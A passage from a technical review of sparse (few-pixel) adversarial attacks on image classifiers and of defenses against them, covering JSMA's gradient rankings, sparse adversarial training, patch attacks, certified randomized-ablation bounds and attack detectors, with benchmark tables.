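| CIFAR-10, training on sparse changes (2) | −0.24 to −0.17 | −0.29 to −0.13 | −0.15 to −0.14 |
| ImageNet, ordinary (1) | −0.17 | −0.21 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity training (4) | 0.06 to 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

The gradient is a weak guide to which pixels to add and often a better one to which pixels to remove, but JSMA never removes any.

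JSMA always picks the pixels with the highest scores, so errors at the top of the ranking matter most. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports the average effect, on four adversarially trained networks, of adding pixels from the top 0.1% of its own ranking, which is about one pixel per CIFAR-10 image and 50 per ImageNet image.

| Network | Predicted change in margin | True change in margin |
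|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity-trained PreAct ResNet-18 | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, l2-trained ResNet-18 | −0.564 | −0.110 |
| ImageNet, Salman ResNet-18 | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ImageNet, Wong ResNet-50 | −0.079 | +0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the top pixel lowers the margin, but by only a sixth to a fifth of the predicted amount. On the two ImageNet networks, changing the pixels that look most promising to the attack raises the margin on average, so adding one tends to make the classifier harder to fool. The pixels with the largest gradients on these networks are also those whose effects change most as their values change.

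GRS, the attack developed from these measurements, also did worse when it followed the ranking of additions too closely. On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, it left 7.4% and 7.8% robust accuracy when it followed the ranking loosely, and 13.0% and 11.0% when it stayed closer to the top. JSMA follows its ranking even more strictly, since it always picks the top-scoring pair and keeps each change without checking whether it helped.

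On CIFAR-10, the ranking is useful despite the low correlations. For the l-infinity-trained PreAct ResNet-18, an estimated 8.6% of swaps would lower the margin if the attack followed the rankings closely, compared with 1.2% of random swaps. The gradient is better at choosing a pixel's colour than at choosing the pixel. On the nine conventionally adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the extreme colour chosen from the gradient was the best of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. The original JSMA uses little of this information because it fixes the direction of change before the attack starts.

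Applying these measurements to JSMA is partly an inference. They come from images that had already survived many steps of a stronger search and are probably harder than average. JSMA starts with clean images, and it can succeed on easy ones even with a poor ranking. The study's score predicts how far the margin will fall over a pixel's full range of movement. JSMA's score ignores both the margin and that range, which adds to the error from using derivatives for full-size changes, so there is little reason to expect its ranking to be more accurate than the study's.

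Sheatsley and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, attacks with JSMA's saliency map did worse after PGD training, relative to attacks without one. The correlations also make it less likely that this happened simply because PGD training made gradients less informative. The gradient's ranking had a correlation of 0.11 to 0.28 with the true effects on adversarially trained networks, and zero on the ordinary one. The studies used different networks and attack settings, but the contrast suggests that the fault may lie in how JSMA combines the derivatives, for instance in its sign tests. Measuring the true effects of the pixels that JSMA's score ranks highest, before and after PGD training, would show whether that is the cause.

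## Training and certifying models against sparse changes (2019 to 2026)

Adversarial training defends against the kinds of changes it searches for, so the obvious defense against sparse attacks is to search for sparse changes during training. But no known search reliably finds the worst k pixels to change, and only a few search steps per image are practical during training. A network may therefore resist the attack used in training but fail against another with the same pixel limit.

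### Retraining on JSMA examples

Combey and colleagues tested the simplest form of adversarial training on MNIST. They ran JSMA, WJSMA and TJSMA on their network, then trained three new networks, each on the original 60,000 images plus 20,000 images altered by one of the attacks. They then ran all three attacks from scratch on each new network, targeting every wrong class in turn. Accuracy on clean test images fell from 99.49% to about 99.3%. Each table cell shows the attack's success rate and, in brackets, the average number of features changed in successful attempts.

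| Images added to training | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.34% (44.6) | 96.98% (38.1) | 98.68% (35.5) |
| From JSMA | 77.94% (54.5) | 84.79% (52.7) | 85.08% (52.8) |
| From WJSMA | 77.61% (56.3) | 90.05% (52.7) | 92.01% (52.2) |
| From TJSMA | 76.42% (54.3) | 86.18% (54.2) | 87.36% (54.5) |

Success rates fell by 7 to 14 points, and the attacks had to change more features. Resistance to one attack carries over to the other two, but the three differ only in how they score features. Oddly, training on JSMA's images protected better against WJSMA and TJSMA than training on those attacks' own images did. This may be chance, because each row reports only one network, and JSMA's success rate differed by almost ten points between two undefended networks in the same paper.

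The retrained networks are still easy to fool. On the network trained with JSMA images, 14.92% of TJSMA attempts failed, so at most 14.92% of the images withstood all nine attempts. One likely reason is that the added images were computed on the old network and weren't updated as the new one learned.

### Sparse adversarial training

Zhong and Liu instead compute new sparse changes for the current weights throughout training. Their method, sparse adversarial training (sAT), repeats four steps:

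1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run up to 20 steps of sPGD, their gradient attack that optimises a mask of pixels and the pixels' colours separately.
3. Stop altering an image once the network misclassifies it.
4. Update the weights on the altered images.

They adjusted sPGD for such short runs. Each batch uses either the projected or the unprojected version, picked at random, which takes no more time than using one version throughout. The attack also draws new random scores after ten steps without a change in the mask, instead of three, because frequent restarts would use up most of the 20 steps. Sparse-RS, the random search, was too weak at 20 steps to be useful for training.

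A second method, sTRADES, puts the same attack into TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean and altered images. Its loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second, weighted by λ, measures how much the network's probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the clean one.

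On CIFAR-10, Zhong and Liu trained with a budget of 120 pixels but tested with 20. The larger training budget partly makes up for the weak search during training, because it makes the attack more likely to include pixels that matter. A random set of 20 pixels out of 1,024 contains any given pixel 2% of the time, while a set of 120 contains it 12% of the time. The next table gives robust accuracy on the whole test set at 20 pixels, with the better of sPGD's two versions for each network.

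| Training | Clean | PGD₀ | sPGD | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD₀ | 77.5% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| PGD₀ with TRADES | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

A network that resists the sparse attack used in its training can still fail against others. The two networks trained with PGD₀ keep 56.0% and 61.1% accuracy under PGD₀, but only 2.4% and 4.5% under sAA, the ensemble of sPGD and Sparse-RS. Their accuracy under sAA is no better than that of the networks trained against l-infinity changes, which were trained without any sparse attack.

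Networks trained on sPGD do much better under every attack in the table. Their clean accuracy is lower than that of an ordinary network of similar design, by about four points for sTRADES and nine for sAT. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, clean accuracy did not appear to fall. The sAT network classified 86.2% of clean images correctly and the ordinary network 83.0%, though on only 500 test images. With 200 pixels changed, accuracy under sAA was 61.2% for the sAT network, which Zhong and Liu had trained with a budget of 1,200 pixels, and 0.0% for the ordinary one. On enlarged traffic signs with 600 pixels changed, it was 85.4% for the sAT network and 0.3% for the ordinary one, with clean accuracy above 99% for both.

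### Gradients that mislead

Later attacks lowered the CIFAR-10 results somewhat. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* retested both networks on 2,000 images with attacks including GRS, which uses the gradient to propose pixel swaps and keeps only those that improve the attack.

| Attack, 20 pixels | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| PGD₀ | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| GreedyPixel | 73.5% | 83.3% |
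| sPGD, projected | 75.4% | 84.0% |
| sPGD, unprojected | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| sAA | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| sAA and GRS combined | 31.9% | 56.3% |

The first five attacks, which all follow gradients, hardly harm the sTRADES network when they change 20 pixels, so testing with them alone would overstate its robustness. sPGD alone leaves 75.0% to 84.0% of images correctly classified across the two networks, while a random search that computes no gradient breaks many more. JSMA also relies on derivatives and never checks whether a change helped, so it would probably look weak here too, although neither study ran it.

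On these two networks, the gradient is worse than random both at ranking pixels to add and at choosing their colours. When the researchers gave a randomly placed pixel the extreme colour indicated by the gradient, the margin fell only 0.84 to 0.90 times as often as with a random extreme colour. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against l-infinity or l2 attacks, the colour indicated by the gradient lowered the margin 1.3 to 3.0 times as often as a random one. A plausible explanation is that training on sPGD made the two networks resistant to the changes that sPGD's gradients lead to, but left them vulnerable to other harmful changes.

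Under these conditions, GRS is much stronger when it checks that each swap helps before keeping it. When it kept every swap, the sTRADES network's robust accuracy was 87.2% instead of 58.0%. It is less clear why GRS beats Sparse-RS on this network. Replacing its gradient-guided choices with random ones weakened an earlier version of GRS, even though no measurement of single changes showed the gradient to be useful. The paper does not explain this.

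### Patches within the same budget

Zhong and Liu also adapted their attacks to changes confined to square patches. The attacker chooses where to place the patches and may give each pixel inside them any colour. Robust accuracy under the patch version of sAA was as follows.

| Images and patches | Most pixels changed | Ordinary training | Training on scattered pixels | Training on the same patches |
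|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two of 3 × 3 | 18 | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one of 5 × 5 | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100, two of 10 × 10 | 200 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet-100, one of 14 × 14 | 196 | 1.7% | 14.6% | 39.6% |

The networks trained on scattered pixels are sTRADES on CIFAR-10 and sAT on ImageNet-100. Zhong and Liu take these results as a sign that adversarial training has trouble with types of change it hasn't seen. The networks' training examples did not include such patches, but the patches were within the training budget. Two 3 × 3 patches contain at most 18 pixels, and the CIFAR-10 network had trained against changes of up to 120 pixels anywhere in the image.

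The patch results also lower the earlier estimates of robust accuracy. Two 3 × 3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so an attacker who may change any 20 pixels can change both patches. The robust accuracy of sTRADES at 20 pixels is therefore at most 46.7%, compared with 61.7% under sAA with scattered pixels and 56.3% under sAA and GRS together. On ImageNet-100, two 10 × 10 patches use the 200 pixels allowed in the earlier test, so the estimate for sAT falls from 61.2% to at most 10.0%. These bounds assume that both sets of tests used the same trained networks, which their identical clean accuracies suggest.

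One reason the patch attack does better may be that it has fewer options to search. There are about 400,000 ways to place two 3 × 3 patches on a CIFAR-10 image but more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels. Neighbouring pixels may also have a larger joint effect in a convolutional network, whose filters combine small areas of the image. Whatever the cause, the attacks on scattered pixels missed many successful changes that their budget allowed.

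sTRADES probably remains more robust than the l-infinity- and l2-trained networks, because it did better under every attack that Zhong and Liu ran on all of them. The size of its advantage is uncertain, since they didn't report patch attacks on the others.

### Training with a single step

Training with 20 attack steps per batch takes a lot of computation. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried to reduce the attack to a single step. Without other changes, this lowered robust accuracy under sAA at 20 pixels from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

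The sAT failure resembles that of FGSM training at large radii. A network trained on one-step changes to 20 pixels correctly classified 77.5% of clean test images but 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack. It evidently learned to handle this particular attack's changes, and perhaps to use them as clues to the label.

The cause differs from the l-infinity case, however, where single-step attacks make changes of the wrong size and smaller versions of the same changes can fool the network. Zhong and colleagues tested for this in sparse attacks by reducing the one-step changes to between 10% and 80% of their original size, but accuracy never fell below 69.1%. They also found that the one-step changes were far from those of sAA in l0 distance, so the attack had changed the wrong pixels. Remedies that only adjust the size of the changes therefore help little. Raising the training budget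 to 120 pixels didn't help enough either, as the model had 32.5% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under sAA.

#### Why the loss is rough

The researchers trace part of the problem to sudden jumps in the gradient used for training. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the worst changes to an image for two sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Under smoothness assumptions on the network, the gradients of the adversarial loss satisfy

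$$\|\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_2)\| \le A\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + B, \qquad B = C_1 \|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + 4C_2$$

The constant $C_2$ limits how fast the logits change with the weights, and $C_1$ limits how fast the logits' derivatives with respect to the weights change with the input. As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term of the bound vanishes, but B may not, because a tiny update can make a completely different set of pixels the worst one, and then the gradient may jump.

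Sparse changes leave more room for such jumps. Two changes that each alter 120 colour pixels, with no pixel in common, can differ by up to 1 in each of 720 features, an l2 distance of about 27. The l2 distance is at most 3.5 between two l-infinity changes of radius 8/255, and at most 1 between two l2 changes of radius 0.5. These are only upper bounds, but Zhong and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss around trained networks and found it sharper in training with a one-pixel budget than in l1, l2 or l-infinity training.

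#### Smoothing the loss

Their first remedy is to train on soft labels. An ordinary label gives the correct class a weight of 1 and every other class 0, whereas a soft label might give "cat" 0.9 and spread the other 0.1 over the remaining classes. One way to obtain soft labels is to average the network's own past predictions. The second remedy is to mix the loss on clean and altered images:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

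Setting α = 0.5 halves the part of B that depends on the distance between the two changes. TRADES resembles both remedies because it includes the clean loss and uses the network's prediction on the clean image as the label for the altered one. The researchers also added random noise to the training images, as in N-FGSM. The table shows robust accuracy under sAA at 20 pixels after one-step training.

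| Training loss | No additions | Past predictions as soft labels | Soft labels and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images only (sAT) | 0.0% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Mix of clean and altered images | 2.6% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| TRADES, attack uses cross-entropy | 31.0% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| TRADES, attack uses the TRADES divergence | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

Mixing the losses has almost no effect on its own, while soft labels prevent the complete failure. The best combination, which reaches 63.0%, is the researchers' proposed method, Fast-LS-l0. They compared it with 20-step training on the same graphics processor, but took the accuracies for plain sAT and sTRADES from the earlier paper by Zhong and Liu.

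| Method | Attack steps | Training time | Clean | sPGD | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 20 | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 20 | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES, soft labels and noise | 20 | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-l0 | 1 | 50 min | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

The one-step method trains in less than a sixth of the time plain sTRADES takes. The resulting network is slightly more robust under sAA, but its clean accuracy is seven points lower. On ImageNet-100, training took 44 hours, compared with 359 for sTRADES.

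The smoothing also appears to make gradients less misleading. The sTRADES network kept 20 points more accuracy under sPGD than under random search, while the gap for the Fast-LS-l0 network was about two points. The measured robustness of Fast-LS-l0 therefore depends less on whether the tester included a random search. The measurement could still be too high, because these tests used scattered pixels, and Zhong and colleagues leave patches to future work.

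### Training on several norms

A network that resists sparse changes may still be open to small changes across the whole image. Zhong and Liu's main tests of sAT and sTRADES include only sparse attacks, so they don't settle this. Tramèr and Boneh, who proved that robustness to different kinds of change can conflict, also proposed two ways to train against several kinds at once. If $S_1, \dots, S_n$ are the sets of allowed changes, the loss on an image is either the worst or the average of the separate adversarial losses:

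$$\max_i \max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\delta \in S_i} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Suppose an image has a loss of 0.2 under an l-infinity attack, 0.5 under an l2 attack and 2.0 under an l1 attack. The first version trains on the loss of 2.0 alone, and the second trains on the average, 0.9.

None of the networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on several attacks did as well against each attack as a network trained only on that one. On MNIST, training with l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks gave only about 50% accuracy against the three together. They attributed this low accuracy to gradient masking.

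In 2020 Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter combined the attacks in a single search. At every step, their method computes one candidate change for each norm, projects it into that norm's allowed set, and continues from the candidate with the highest loss, so the norm can change between steps. On CIFAR-10, they reported 47.0% accuracy against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks together, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

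Neither group included an l0 limit like the one sAT uses. Their l1 attacks are the closest, but the radius of 12 that Maini and his co-authors used on CIFAR-10 allows full changes to only four colour pixels. An attacker who can change 20 pixels can make a change five times as large in l1. Training of this kind may help against sparse attacks, as l1 training does, but the results in the three norms don't show how much.

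### Certificates

The patch results show how much measuring robust accuracy with attacks can overestimate it. A certificate instead proves that no change to a given number of pixels can alter the classifier's prediction for an image. The share of images that are classified correctly and have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced randomized ablation, a defense against sparse changes. The classifier keeps a few randomly chosen pixels of an image, blanks out the rest and predicts a label. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label. The network receives a special code for blanked pixels to distinguish them from black ones.

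An attacker's changes matter only when the classifier happens to keep at least one changed pixel. If an image has d pixels, the classifier keeps m of them and the attacker changes r, the probability of this is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-r}{m} \Big/ \binom{d}{m}$$

If none of the kept pixels were changed, the network receives the same input as before the attack and gives the same label. The attack can therefore lower the correct label's share of the vote, p, by at most Δ. If p − Δ is greater than one half, the correct label still wins.

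If an image has ten pixels and the classifier keeps two, there are 45 possible pairs. Of these, 36 exclude any given changed pixel, so Δ = 1 − 36/45 = 0.2. If the correct label has 80% of the vote, it keeps at least 60% after the attack, and the image is certified against any change to one pixel. With two changed pixels, only 28 pairs exclude both, and Δ rises to 0.38. The guaranteed share is then 42%, which is too low for a certificate, although the attack might still fail.

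The number of kept pixels limits how many changed pixels the method can certify against. If the classifier keeps 45 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, Δ is 0.38 for eight changed pixels and exceeds one half from 12 onwards, so this rule cannot certify any image against more than 11 changed pixels, even if every vote is correct. Keeping fewer pixels raises the limit but leaves the network less of the image to classify from. In practice the classifier can only sample the votes, so it uses a conservative estimate of p, and the guarantee holds with high probability.

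Levine and Feizi certified more than half of the MNIST test images against any change to eight pixels. Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd later obtained larger certificates without random sampling. They divide the pixels among many models, so that each pixel affects only one model's vote. If 60 models vote for the correct class and 30 for the runner-up, an attacker has to switch 15 votes to produce a tie, so changing 14 pixels can't change the prediction. They reported median certificates of 12 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, so at least half of the test images in each dataset were guaranteed against changes to that many pixels. A better attack can't lower these certificates, unlike the results for sAT and sTRADES.

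### Detecting sparse attacks

A system can also try to detect altered images and reject them. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compares the network's prediction on an image with its predictions on simplified copies, which have fewer colour levels or are smoothed across neighbouring pixels. A large disagreement marks the image as suspicious. The detector caught 98% of adversarial images on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false alarms, across eleven attacks that included JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack. The attacker in those tests didn't know of the detector, and Xu and colleagues write that its robustness against one who does needs further study. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests images in batches, comparing the network's internal features on incoming images with those on known clean ones. It flagged 82% of batches of ten altered CIFAR-10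 images, and nearly all batches of 20, against an attacker who knew of the detector and tried to evade it. But that attacker used PGD with changes of up to 4/255, so the result is little evidence of how well USAD would detect a sparse attack designed to evade it. Detection also weakened as the share of clean images in a batch grew, so a single altered image sent among many clean ones would be harder to catch.
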